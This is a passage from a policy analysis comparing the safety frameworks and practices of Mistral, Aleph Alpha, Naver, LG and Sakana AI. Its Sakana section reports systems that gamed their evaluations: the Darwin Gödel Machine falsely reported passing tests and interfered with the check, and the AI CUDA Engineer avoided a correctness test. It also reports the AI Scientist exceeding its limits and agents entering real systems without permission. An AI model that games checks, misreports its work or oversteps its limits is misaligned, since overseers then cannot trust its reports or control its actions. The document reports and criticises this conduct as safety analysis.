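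By September 2026 Mistral had become more willing to discuss the dangers of AI agents. It told the news agency AFP that AI models become powerful actors when they have some freedom to act and access to tools, and that careless use of agents had already had serious consequences. According to Estado de Minas' *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores* (2026), it said that safe use required suitable computing infrastructure, supervision and strict separation of access rights. It also accused some companies of promoting rules designed to favour them over competitors. On X the day before, Mensch had advised companies to keep building their own AI systems at full speed, and said that if they did, there would be no apocalypse for them.

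Two weeks later he was blunter, telling CNBC that the American debate on safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He said that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", so companies need systems to contain them. Mistral, he said, gives its customers ways to monitor their agents. He had no plans to slow the development of advanced models. He called the American laboratories' lead "not extremely large" and expected Mistral's next generation to close much of the gap.

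Mensch had some evidence for the charge of negligence. That month an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission. In July, Anthropic had described three cases in which its models reached the internet during a test and got into an organisation's real systems. Both companies have extensive safety frameworks, so a published framework evidently does not guarantee careful operation. But OpenAI had also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the interview because the model did not meet its safety standards. Mistral has not publicly withheld a model for that reason.

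The incidents also show a problem with containment, Mensch's own remedy. It has to work every time, and it failed at a company with far more money and safety staff than most of Mistral's customers. It also depends on the person running the model wanting containment, and a criminal who has downloaded the weights has no reason to monitor his agents as a bank would. Mensch's proposals address accidents among well-meaning users better than deliberate misuse.

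His case for open weights rests largely on another danger, dependence on foreign suppliers. In the foreword to the playbook, he warns that without action Europe risks surveillance, economic decline, strategic weakness and the erosion of its democratic freedoms. For someone who ranks these risks above AI catastrophe, slowing down is itself dangerous because it keeps Europe reliant on American and Chinese companies for longer.

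Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reported that Mistral was pitching the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. They had reason to worry, because in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release, citing national security. Nobody can withdraw a model that a hospital or ministry already holds on its own machines. Mistral similarly argues that in cyber defence, a model's refusal or a lost connection could leave an organisation without help in the middle of an attack.

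Critics of open weights can accept all of this and still object that the same permanence protects attackers, since the developer can no longer block a user or repair a safeguard. Whether the gains in independence and defence outweigh that harm depends on how dangerous the model's abilities are. They may well do so if Large 4 adds little to what attackers can already do, but almost certainly would not if a later model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Mistral's position would be stronger if it said at what point between these two cases it would stop publishing weights.

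Both sides also have money at stake. Mistral sells open models and monitoring tools, and a general slowdown would leave it behind its American rivals. Investors have accused Anthropic of wanting regulation to lock in its lead. These interests justify examining each side's claims carefully, but they do not show which side is right about the risk.

Mensch knows the arguments about catastrophic AI risk and rejects them, so Mistral's thin safety record is not the result of ignorance. A defender of the effective-altruist explanation could say that ideas alone rarely persuade a chief executive and that Mistral lacks employees who would press the case internally. But Mensch's beliefs and Mistral's business model would also be enough to produce this record, and company documents can't distinguish between these causes.

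### Aleph Alpha's research and change of business

Aleph Alpha was more technically ambitious when it began than it is now. Jonas Andrulis, who had worked on AI at Apple, co-founded it in Heidelberg in 2019. By 2022 its largest Luminous language model had 70 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. German politicians and newspapers treated the company as a possible European rival to OpenAI.

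Its best-known safety-related research was on explainability, which means showing why a model gave a particular answer. In 2023 its researchers and academic colleagues described a method called AtMan. Language models use a mechanism called attention to set how much each part of a text influences the next word. AtMan reduces the attention given to one word or passage, runs the model again and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. A large drop means the answer depended heavily on that word or passage. Repeating this across the text shows which parts mattered most. AtMan is practical for large models because it avoids the memory-intensive calculations that many earlier methods used.

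If a civil servant asks a model whether an applicant qualifies for a housing benefit, the map can show whether the answer depended on the relevant clause of the regulation or on something irrelevant, such as the applicant's name. That makes mistakes and discrimination easier to catch. The map would not reveal whether the model could help design a weapon or was pursuing a hidden aim. Some researchers hope that related methods for studying a model's inner workings will one day detect hidden aims, but Aleph Alpha built its tool so that people could check answers. The tool is mainly a service-level safety measure, though a technically serious one.

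Explainability also became part of what the company sold. Public agencies and regulated industries often have to justify their decisions, so Aleph Alpha offered its models together with tools for tracing answers to sources and help complying with European law. In November 2023 it announced about $500 million in funding from mainly German investors, including Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl.

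Less than a year later, in August 2024, Aleph Alpha changed direction and introduced PhariaAI, software that companies and governments can use to build and manage AI applications, including ones that use other developers' models. The next month, Andrulis told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough to sustain a business. Training leading models had become too expensive for the income it brought in, and the company's customers mostly wanted help using AI.

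Aleph Alpha returned to training language models with Kolibri, released in October 2026, but did not return to competing for the frontier. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) listed the model's selling points as specialisation in German, respect for European law and some efficiency when spread across many machines, and noted that it was not the best-performing open reasoning model. In *Kolibri and Europe’s Emerging Industrial AI Ecosystem*, Hoeijmakers (2026) was more interested in the industrial capital and cloud infrastructure around the company. Schwarz, a shareholder, supplies some of both. The planned merger would give control of Aleph Alpha largely to Cohere, a Canadian developer that has a published framework.

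### Whether Aleph Alpha is still a test

Aleph Alpha has no known framework with capability thresholds, but little can be concluded from this. Safety frameworks are meant for the most capable models, and a company whose model is less capable than many free ones can reasonably conclude that releasing it adds almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. American companies that build small models for business customers rarely publish frameworks either.

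Aleph Alpha's earlier history does not help much either. The company came closest to the frontier in 2022 and early 2023, before Anthropic published the first of the major frameworks in September 2023. It changed course in August 2024, before most of today's frameworks existed. It therefore had only about a year in which to follow the American example while still trying to build leading models, and it was already falling behind by then.

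Aleph Alpha did safety research without any visible help from effective altruists, in a country that has nearly as many of them per head as the United States. Its customers wanted answers they could check, and it did original work to provide them. Customer demand can therefore motivate real research, but these customers asked about reliability, privacy and legal compliance, and there's no sign that Aleph Alpha sold them tests for severe risks.

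The European evidence on frontier-safety practice therefore comes mostly from Mistral, which is still trying to catch up with the leading developers. It has done some pre-release testing for cyber risks and signed two sets of international commitments, but four months after the Future of Life Institute's recommendation it still had no public framework.

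## Company records in Korea: Naver and LG

Naver, unlike Mistral, published the framework it had promised at the Seoul summit. The framework came out in June 2024, less than a month after the summit and eight months before the deadline, and covered loss of control. In July 2026 Naver issued a new version that has no loss-of-control category. LG AI Research never promised a framework, but it has published detailed accounts of how it looks for harmful behaviour in its models. South Korea is a cleaner test of the effective-altruist explanation than France or Germany.

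### Naver's framework of June 2024

In its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024), Naver divided the main dangers of AI into loss of control and misuse. It defined loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and wrote that this went far beyond the effects of current automation. Its main example of misuse was developing biochemical weapons.

Naver sorted AI systems into three levels to watch for loss of control. It planned no regular evaluations for ordinary large models, which it called hyperscale AI. It aimed to evaluate frontier AI, which it defined as the most capable systems available now or in the next few years, every three months, and sooner if performance rose sixfold. It put off deciding how to evaluate "future AI" until such systems exist.

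Performance is hard to express as a single number, so Naver suggested using the amount of computation used in training as an indicator. If one model took 10²⁴ operations to train, a successor that took 6 × 10²⁴ would need an evaluation at once, even if the last evaluation had been only a month earlier.

This schedule specified when to evaluate a model but not what to look for. Naver wrote that it wanted to see whether the risk of losing control grows as AI systems advance. It named no test for this, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer or hide what it is doing, and no result that would make it stop. That is probably why METR found no capability threshold in the text. A sixfold increase triggered another evaluation but not stronger safeguards.

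Naver used a matrix to assess the risk of misuse. Staff were to ask whether a system had a general or special purpose, and how much it needed guardrails, meaning technical or policy measures to prevent harm.

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until further safety measures are in place |
| Special purpose | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

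Suppose Naver trained a version of HyperCLOVA X, its main family of language models, for the special purpose of helping chemists design new materials. If staff judged that the model would be of little use to a weapon maker, they would put it in the bottom-left cell and open it only to authorised users, such as verified employees of a chemical company. If testers then found that it could plan the production of a nerve agent, Naver would move it to the bottom-right cell and not deploy it.

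A general chatbot with the same knowledge of chemistry would belong in the top-right cell. Naver would hold it back, restrict the dangerous ability, and release it once the guardrails had proved effective.

Naver never defined a "high" need for guardrails, so two teams could put the same model in different cells. Its press release also described a milder rule, under which Naver would withhold any system that needed extensive safety measures, whatever its purpose, but only until it had reduced the risks enough. Even so, Naver had said publicly that it would hold back a product that could help make weapons, and Mistral has made no such statement.

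### The rewrite of July 2026

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) is about services rather than models. Naver names three groups to protect: users, other members of society, and what it calls the AI service ecosystem. It also names three values: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. Pairing each group with each value gives nine types of risk. For example, a shopping agent that sent customers to a fraudulent seller would threaten the economic value of users.

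Staff then judge how much a service could affect these groups and values, and whether it falls in a "special domain". Naver takes that category from South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, which singles out high-impact uses of AI. For services outside the special domain, staff also consider how widely people will use them.

| Subject | June 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Naver assesses | AI systems, chiefly language models | Services, including those that combine several models |
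| Loss of control | Named and defined | No category |
| Weapons | Biochemical weapons named | Not named, though they could fall under life and physical safety |
| Evaluation interval | Three months for frontier AI | None fixed |
| Capability trigger | Sixfold rise in performance | None |
| Strictest outcome in the matrix | Do not deploy | Assess impact before launch and keep evaluating afterwards |
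| Final decision | Board's risk management committee | Board's risk management committee |

Under the new matrix, the general chatbot with dangerous knowledge of chemistry would probably count as a "notable" risk, because it is a widely used service outside the special domain, and staff would have to set up suitable safety measures before launch. They could still discover the danger, since a nerve agent threatens people's lives, and conclude that the service did not meet Naver's safety standards. But Naver describes its safety evaluation as a check on whether a service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate outputs. Naver does not tell staff to check whether a model could help make a weapon.

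The new version probably lacks the conditions for halting deployment, and perhaps also the timing and frequency of evaluations, two of the five elements that METR found in the 2024 text.

Naver strengthened its organisation in March 2026 by creating the AI Safety Center, a dedicated office under the company's chief corporate responsibility officer. The teams that build models and run services apply the framework with guidance from the centre. The centre and a risk management working group form a second layer, and the board's risk management committee makes the final decisions.

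The board also made the final decisions under the 2024 framework, but the Future AI Center, which then brought teams together to discuss risks, was mainly a research body. Naver says the new centre is independent of the teams it supports, and promises regular progress reports and advice from independent outside experts. Responsibility for safety is therefore clearer than it was, although the framework now requires much less on severe risks.

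Naver has most likely kept its 2024 text as a record. It now calls the text a beta version and writes that it has refined the old misuse risks for use in AI services, but does not say what happened to the rest. The old procedures may still apply, since Naver still hosts the text and the cover now names the AI Safety Center, which did not exist in 2024, as the manager.

### Whether Naver carried out the 2024 evaluations

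A three-month schedule would have produced about eight rounds of evaluation between the two frameworks. None of their results appears to be public.

Most of the safety tests that Naver has described are of another kind. In April 2024, before the first framework, its *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) included tests of harmlessness. HyperCLOVA X scored highest among the models compared, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*. That month Naver also held a public contest in which participants tried to make language models misbehave in seven areas, including cyberattacks, bias, disinformation and illegal content. In a blog post that August, Naver (2024) said its own testers regularly covered 14 areas, including hate speech, violence, biased information, factual errors and copyright infringement.

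In December 2024 Naver presented its safety policies at the United Nations in Geneva. Ha Jung-woo, who then headed the Future AI Center, said Naver was "effectively enforcing specific and realistic safety policies". This suggests that some of its policies were in use, but it doesn't show that anyone had evaluated a model for loss of control.

Naver called HyperCLOVA X "a frontier AI model" in the August blog post, so by its own description the three-month rule applied. It could have avoided the rule by classing its models as hyperscale AI, for which the framework required no evaluation.

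Naver may have run the evaluations without publishing the results, as companies often do. But in Seoul it had promised to report publicly on how it was carrying out its commitments. Staff would also have struggled to run an evaluation for which the framework named no test.

### Why loss of control disappeared

Naver gives three reasons for the rewrite: it is building AI into its search, shopping and other services; those services now often combine several models, some from other developers; and policy and law have changed, including through the AI Basic Act. Lee (2026) reported in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework* that Song Dae-seop, who leads the company's AI safety policy, gave much the same account at a forum in Seoul. None of these reasons is directly about loss of control.

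One possible explanation is that Naver's staff never thought hard about loss of control. The company published its first framework within four weeks of a summit where governments and rival developers had discussed such dangers. Two months later, in the August blog post, it explained loss of control quite differently. It wrote that open-source release makes frontier AI hard to monitor, and that people may hand too much power or too many decisions to AI. That is closer to careless use than to a system its makers can no longer correct. If Naver's staff had thought hard about the danger, they would probably have described it more consistently.

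However, Naver chose to include human disempowerment and to set a timetable for checking on it. Naver did not have to mention loss of control, and G42 left it off its initial list.

Naver may also have written a framework that suits its products. When a service combines several models, testing each one separately can miss failures that arise from the combination. A company whose search engine reaches tens of millions of people can do a lot of ordinary harm through bad medical advice or a shopping agent that spends money wrongly. Naver could reasonably give these problems priority over human disempowerment, and its new procedures are better suited to them. Lee reports that the company has already used the new review process on a service called AI Tab, from design to launch.

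This explanation fits the consumer business better than the rest of the group. In June 2026 Naver Cloud, a subsidiary, unveiled a small model for military use in drones and tactical vehicles (OECD, *Naver Cloud Unveils Lightweight AI Model for Military Applications in South Korea*, 2026). The next month it agreed to develop command and battlefield-awareness systems with Korea University (OECD, *Naver Cloud and Korea University Partner to Develop Military AI Systems*, 2026). Whether soldiers can override a drone's model is a question of control, even if a model that small isn't going to disempower humanity. Naver wrote its new framework for "a daily tool for humanity" and does not explain how it would apply to a weapons programme.

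Naver also expects its consumer services to include more agents, which reason and act on their own within limits the user sets. It promises to examine any new risks they create. The company is therefore removing loss of control from its framework while giving its systems more freedom to act.

The AI Basic Act explains some of the wording. Naver took the category of high-impact AI in its matrix from the law and published the new text less than six months after the law took effect. But complying with the law explains what Naver added much better than what it removed, because Naver could have adopted the new categories and still kept a page on loss of control.

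Naver's products and the law together explain most of its new framework. Naver dropped the loss-of-control category without giving a reason, and the best explanation seems to be that the concern had little support within the company. Naver might have concluded that its models were too weak to pose the danger, which would be a reasonable argument, but it has not said so. If the company had employed people who worried about loss of control, they would probably have pressed for at least an explanation.

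That gives some support to the effective-altruist explanation, which predicts that safety commitments will be fragile where nobody inside the company believes in them. The support is limited because it rests on a guess about what Naver's staff believed. Naver's case also shows that a government summit can lead a Korean company to include loss of control in its framework without any known involvement by effective altruists, even if the summit cannot ensure that it stays there.

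### LG's ethics process

LG AI Research has built its safety work around ethics and human rights. Its five principles, announced in 2022, are humanity, fairness, safety, accountability and transparency. The *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026) relates the company's work to a UNESCO recommendation and to South Korea's national guidelines on AI ethics. The company is developing a free online course with UNESCO and assesses products for an ethics certificate run by the engineering association IEEE. This ethics and human rights tradition is separate from effective altruism and influences LG's published work much more than effective altruism does.

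Since 2024 LG has required an ethical impact assessment for its AI projects, and a project can't move to its next stage without one. Each team describes its project, lists what could go wrong and plans remedies. It then gives each remedy a priority, a responsible person and a deadline. When the project ends, the team checks whether it has done what it planned.

In 2025 LG assessed about 60 projects and identified 219 potential risks. Data problems made up 60% of the risks, most often unrepresentative data, copyright and poor data preparation. LG reports that teams carried out 82% of the planned remedies. It says the rest were not carried out mainly because projects were postponed or work continued in a later phase.

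LG's process is more thorough than a statement of principles, but it deals almost entirely with service-level safety. Its closest example to a severe risk is potential misuse by users, which it lists alongside problems such as unclear responsibilities. LG gives far more attention to legal risk, and built an AI agent that traces where training data came from. Out of 2,852 datasets with apparently permissive licences, the agent found only 605 that LG could safely use in a commercial model.

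In 2025 LG also formed an AI Safety Task Force of specialists in ethics, policy, model research and product planning. Its job is to make the EXAONE models and the company's chatbot safer, and it also develops a list of 226 types of harm that LG uses to test its models.

### What LG tests for

LG's list has four parts: universal human values, social safety, sensitive Korean issues, and future risks. The company wrote it partly because international standards can miss local harms, such as prejudice against people who have fled North Korea.

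It also lists several severe risks, including the manufacture of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks on power grids, AI systems that evade human oversight, and systems that replicate themselves without permission. One entry covers the promotion of artificial general intelligence without adequate alignment research or "consideration of existential risks". LG published all this in February 2026, five months before Naver left loss of control out of its new framework. LG is therefore concerned about AI catastrophe, wherever that concern came from.

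LG turned the list into KGC-Safety, a test of 2,260 items, with at least ten for each type of harm. Some items are plain questions, while others are long conversations or attempts to trick the model. Graders check each answer against five criteria for the relevant type of harm, and the answer fails if it breaches any of them.

LG's KGC-Safety test can only show whether a model gives an acceptable answer when someone raises a subject such as self-replication. A dangerous-capability evaluation might instead give the model access to a computer and see whether it could replicate itself. KGC-Safety also gives similar weight to very different harms, so nerve agents count for little more than insults to traditional Korean dress.

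The *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026), which LG published in January, compares its model with several others on this test. It also gives results on WildJailbreak, an outside test of whether models resist harmful requests, including disguised ones. Higher scores indicate safer models.

| Model | KGC-Safety | Future-risk part of KGC-Safety | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE (LG) | 96.1 | 95 | 89.9 |
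| EXAONE 4.0 (LG) | 58.0 | 46.7 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 92.5 | 90.3 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.0 | 62.5 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 66.2 | 54.7 | 85.5 |

K-EXAONE did much better than LG's previous model on both tests, and better than the two Chinese models. But it beat OpenAI's model only on LG's own test, KGC-Safety. LG had used the same 226 types of harm to organise its red-teaming, and then trained EXAONE on the weaknesses its testers found. A high KGC-Safety score therefore partly reflects how well LG trained the model for its own list of harms.

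LG released the weights of EXAONE 4.0 in July 2025, and people downloaded them more than 500,000 times within two weeks. On the test LG later published, 42% of the model's answers were unsafe, and LG cannot recall the downloaded copies.

LG has since used an outside test that concentrates on more serious harm. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,235 adversarial tasks in English and Korean, written by researchers at Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data and tests, and at the government's Korea AI Safety Institute. Of the tasks, 389 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats. The rest cover political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information.

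Graders check whether an answer contains particular kinds of harmful help and give the most dangerous kinds three times the weight of the least dangerous. For example, if they check for one item with a weight of three and three items with a weight of one, an answer that contains only the first gets a risk score of 3 out of 6, or 50%.

The first K-EXAONE scored 60.9 on ROK-FORTRESS, according to *K EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B*, LG AI Research's model card for its successor. LG presents the results so that higher is safer. The score was 35 points below the model's result on LG's own test, which suggests that the in-house result overstated how safely the model handles severe misuse. K-EXAONE 2.0, announced in July 2026, scored 89.5 on ROK-FORTRESS and 99.8 on KGC-Safety. LG's announcement reported an average of 94.6 and said this was higher than the averages for leading Chinese models.

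The improvement on ROK-FORTRESS is LG's best published evidence of work on severe risk. It shows that the model has become less willing to help attackers. Like Mistral's refusal rates, the improvement does not measure what the model can do, because Lee and colleagues score a safe refusal as zero risk.

### LG's release terms

That limitation matters because LG publishes its weights. K-EXAONE came with LG's own licence, which banned illegal use, misinformation, discriminatory content and anything that caused physical or financial harm. LG could end the agreement if a user broke these terms, and the user would then have to destroy every copy. Companies also needed a separate agreement to distribute the model commercially.

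LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such rules on ethical use. The new model has 750 billion parameters, about three times as many as the old one. LG said it wanted others to be able to inspect, deploy and build on the model. The earlier restrictions would hardly have stopped a criminal, so the change probably makes little difference to severe misuse, but LG now relies almost entirely on the model's training to prevent misuse.

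LG does not appear to have published a capability threshold, a dangerous-capability evaluation of a model with its refusals removed, or any condition under which it would keep a model's weights private. It could argue, as Aleph Alpha could, that its model was well behind the best open ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, LG's K-EXAONE scored 13.6, compared with 25.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. LG would need a different argument if it reached its stated goal of top-tier performance.

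The Korean state is the most visible outside influence on LG's safety testing. LG trained K-EXAONE with support from a government programme that provides computing power for large Korean models, and it has reported scores on a test that a government institute helped write. It also presented its ethics work at meetings held by the Korean and Japanese safety institutes. None of this has a known link to effective altruism. LG's record is therefore modest evidence against the idea that companies need effective altruists before they will test for severe misuse at all, but its tests are much less demanding than the evaluations a full safety framework requires.

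### Samsung and other Korean developers

Samsung Electronics also signed the Seoul commitments, and has a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or appliance instead of in a data centre. A framework limited to models that small has little bearing on severe risks. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training at SK Telecom, which also builds large Korean models. The company collects harmful requests in English and Korean, together with harmless ones that a cautious model might wrongly refuse. A second model then writes answers, using whichever of 50 sets of safety rules fits the topic and task. The answers explain any refusal in ordinary language and suggest a safe alternative where possible. This is service-level safety, like most of LG's work. For ROK-FORTRESS, Lee and colleagues also tested Kakao's Kanana 2 and Upstage's Solar Open alongside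 the models from Naver and LG.

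## Company records in Japan: Sakana AI and the larger firms

Unlike the other four companies, Sakana AI has researchers working directly on AI that improves itself. They have reported that some of their systems gamed their own tests or exceeded the limits set for them, and they have described precautions against this. However, the company does not appear to have a safety framework, and in June 2026 it opened a laboratory devoted to self-improving AI.

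### What Sakana builds

Sakana's model-merging software combines the parameters of existing models in many ways, keeps the combinations that score best and repeats the process. Sakana's later systems apply the same evolutionary approach to computer programs and to AI research. In the announcement of its new laboratory, Sakana AI lists most of the systems below as steps towards self-improvement.

| System | Year | What it does | Reported result |
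|---|---|---|---|
| LLM² | 2024 | Uses language models to invent ways of training language models | A new training method, DiscoPOP |
| AI Scientist | 2024–2026 | Carries out a machine-learning study, from the idea to the finished paper | One paper scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 2025 | Rewrites its own code to become a better programmer | Success on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50% |
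| ShinkaEvolve | 2025 | Evolves programs for scientific problems | Solved a hard optimisation problem with 150 attempts |
| Digital Red Queen | 2026 | Sets AI-written programs against each other in a simulated computer | Increasingly robust strategies |
| Fugu | 2026 | Coordinates other developers' models | Scores close to those of the leading models |

A company can do this work without training a very large model. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of the software problems with the best program the system had found, compared with 19% with the original program. Code that one laboratory writes around a model can therefore make another laboratory's model much more capable, and the second laboratory's safety tests may not have covered the combination.

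Automated research could also speed up AI development until people can no longer check each step. Sakana's systems were far from that point when the company described them. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the code around a fixed model, and one run took about two weeks. The AI Scientist's successful paper had serious flaws, including an overlap of about 57% between its training and test data. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an assessment by outside academics, noted that the system's most enthusiastic reviewers had not tried it.

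Sakana also plans to train more of its own models. At a symposium in Tokyo in October, Sakana AI (2026) announced a family of language models, provisionally called Sawara, that it will train from scratch. It hopes to release a small Sawara model in spring 2027. David Ha, the chief executive, said the company would refine its models in a self-improvement loop run by the AI Scientist.

### Safety in the AI Scientist papers

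The AI Scientist uses existing language models to propose a hypothesis, check it against published work, write and run the experiments, and draft a paper. A second program then reviews the draft.

The first version of Sakana AI's automated research system, the AI Scientist, ran with little sandboxing, meaning isolation from the rest of the computer. It sometimes exceeded limits that the researchers had set for its experiments, and in one case a person had to step in. *The AI Scientist* (2024) says this had implications for AI safety and recommends that anyone running the system isolate it strictly, restrict its internet access and cap its storage. The paper also describes some benefits of the lack of guardrails, because the system had fixed a mistake by the researchers that would otherwise have stopped its experiments.

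Their discussion of future dangers was more specific than anything in Mistral's usage policy. They wrote that if a system like this could send instructions to automated biology laboratories, it might create a dangerous virus or poison without its supervisor intending it. It might also produce malware. They called on the machine-learning community to make aligning such systems an immediate priority. But they also released the code, so its safe use depended on other people following their advice.

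The next two papers focused on the integrity of science. For *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the researchers submitted three AI-written papers to a conference workshop, with the organisers' consent and approval from an ethics board at the University of British Columbia. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI and could decline to review them. One paper scored 6.33 out of 10, above the acceptance threshold. The researchers withdrew it, as agreed in advance, because they did not want to set a precedent before scientists had settled on rules for AI-written research.

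Yamada, Lange and colleagues gave a fuller account of the same experiment in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, published in *Nature* in March 2026. They also found that the quality of the papers rose with each generation of underlying model. In the main text, they list dangerous experiments among concerns such as overworked reviewers, inflated credentials and lost jobs, and they call in a single sentence for more research on keeping open-ended AI safe and aligned with human values. The researchers took care over the workshop, but most of it protected reviewers and the scientific record. They gave less space to the severe dangers they had described in 2024 as the system improved.

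### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues discuss loss of control more directly. Their system starts with one programming agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, the system picks an agent, usually one that has scored well, and that agent studies its failures and edits its own code. The system then gives the new version a programming test and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The researchers ran 80 rounds.

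The researchers saw two dangers in this process. It selects for test scores, so if the tests leave out safety, each generation could drift further from what people want. The code could also become too complicated for people to understand and control. The researchers therefore ran every agent in a sandbox with a strict time limit, let it change only its own code, and recorded every change. They did not use the resulting agents in real software development. They also suggested giving such systems an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest and halt it.

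The system gamed its tests despite the precautions. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post on Sakana AI's website, the system sometimes reported that its code had passed tests it had never run. The researchers then scored it on how well it avoided such false reports. Some versions improved, but others got a perfect score by interfering with the check. The researchers noticed this because they could trace every change.

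Sakana deserves credit for publishing this. The incident shows that a sandbox limits the damage a system can do outside it but does not make the system's reports honest. Tracing changes worked for 80 rounds of readable code, but it would be much harder with thousands of rounds, or if the model itself were retrained, which Zhang and colleagues mention as a future direction.

Their precautions were frontier-safety practice on a small scale, but they set no level of ability at which they would stop work or tighten the safeguards. In their frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have treated the ability to automate AI research as a reason for stronger safeguards. Sakana measures much the same ability but presents the results as progress, as Mistral does with its cybersecurity scores.

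### The AI CUDA Engineer correction

In February 2025 Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrites machine-learning code to run faster on Nvidia's chips. The company claimed that it made some programs 10 to 100 times faster. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user found that some of the results were bogus, because the system had avoided the test of whether its code gave correct answers.

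In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana admitted the error and wrote, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers." It said it had strengthened the evaluation and would revise the paper. Its website also lists an interview in which Ha discussed the mistake, and a follow-up later that year on building a more robust benchmark.

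Sakana responded well to a failure it should have caught before the announcement. It had already seen the AI Scientist exceed its limits, so it had reason to expect that a system might exploit a weak test. The failure mostly harmed Sakana's reputation. In a self-improving system, the same weakness could lead the developer to keep the versions that are best at fooling the evaluation. If the company kept that system private, outside users could not check its results.

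### The self-improvement laboratory

Sakana's new Recursive Self-Improvement Lab aims to build AI agents that write, test and verify the code of the models they run on. The company expects this to need only modest computing power, which would let countries such as Japan build advanced AI without the largest data centres. If that is right, self-improving AI would also be harder to contain, because many more organisations could build it.

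Sakana AI acknowledged that its systems had found shortcuts around their constraints, and that some self-modifications had passed tests but failed in use. It called such failures the field's central engineering problem. Riethmüller reported in *AIs that program themselves* that Sakana had promised to publish negative results and build verifiable safety mechanisms into its self-improvement loops. These commitments are useful, but they don't specify what a mechanism must verify or who would stop the work if it failed.

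Anthropic had recently warned that people could lose control if AI developed faster than institutions could react, and had suggested that a global pause on frontier development was worth considering. The Decoder observed that Sakana concentrated instead on the benefits. Sakana's advertisement for research staff at the laboratory lists no safety research among the duties, which include discovering "new laws of machine intelligence", building simulators and applying evolutionary methods to cybersecurity.

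Sakana does not appear to have published a capability threshold, an outside dangerous-capability evaluation or a condition for halting development. It made no promise in Seoul to do so, and METR's March 2025 list of twelve developers with frameworks includes no Japanese developer. Sakana's precautions therefore apply to particular experiments, and no public commitment requires the next team to adopt them.

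Sakana AI (2026) announced its closest thing to a safety team, the Security Research Group, only on 20 November 2026. The group will study AI-driven cyber defence and "the security and safety of AI itself". It is separate from the commercial business and plans to publish benchmarks and practical guidance. One of its research questions is how to check an automated repair against criteria that the automation cannot rewrite, which is close to the problem the Darwin Gödel Machine exposed.

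Sakana AI was still hiring the founding researchers of its Security Research Group when it announced the group. Sakana AI's *Member of Technical Staff (Security Research Group)* lists their duties, which include assessing how others could misuse new techniques and forming testable hypotheses from questions such as whether an agent is safe to deploy. The group's work on AI safety will begin with the agents that defenders use. Sakana does not seem to have given the group authority over the company's products or its self-improvement laboratory, so for now the group can do research but not block releases.

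### Fugu and Sakana's customers

In June 2026, Sakana AI released Fugu, a language model that divides a task among other developers' models and combines their answers. The company's *Sakana Fugu* compares the stronger version, Fugu Ultra, with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, neither of which Fugu uses, and advertises "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". If one developer withdraws access, Fugu switches to another's models.

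The American government had just restricted Fable 5, and Sakana was offering similar performance from Fugu Ultra, which combines models that remained available. This protects a Japanese bank or ministry against a foreign government's decisions, but it also weakens a safeguard. The comparison used standard tests of engineering, science and reasoning, so it does not show that Fugu Ultra matched Fable 5 at anything dangerous. But the developers of the underlying models had tested them separately. In Fugu Ultra, each model may see only part of a task, and a request that one model would refuse as a whole can look harmless in pieces.

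Sakana should therefore test the combined system, but its launch announcement mentions no dangerous-capability evaluation. The announcement quotes a cybersecurity engineer who said that Fugu stayed within its instructions and avoided destructive actions during a security assessment, but one customer's favorable account is weak evidence of safety. The lack of a published evaluation is more serious now that Sakana has released Fugu-Cyber, a version for cybersecurity work.

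Sakana AI has announced work for several large institutions. It is testing a lending assistant on real cases with the bank MUFG, and building tools for Daiwa Securities and the banking group SMBC. Japan's defence ministry has hired it to study and test AI for analysis, and the communications ministry has paid for a system that detects disinformation. Its advisers include Michael Rogers, a retired American admiral who once led the National Security Agency, and a former CIA station chief. In 2025 Sakana won an award in a US–Japanese defence competition, to which it had submitted proposals on biodefence and disinformation.

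The defence ministry may set strict security conditions without publishing them. But these customers, like other buyers of sovereign AI, have little reason to ask about loss of control, so they are unlikely to fill that gap, the largest in Sakana's record.

### A link to effective altruism

Sakana has some connection to effective altruism. *The AI Scientist*, which contains the company's first substantial warning about dangerous AI systems, acknowledges a grant from Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to the movement. The other supporters were mostly Canadian research bodies and American donors, so the grant probably went to the university researchers on the project rather than to Sakana.

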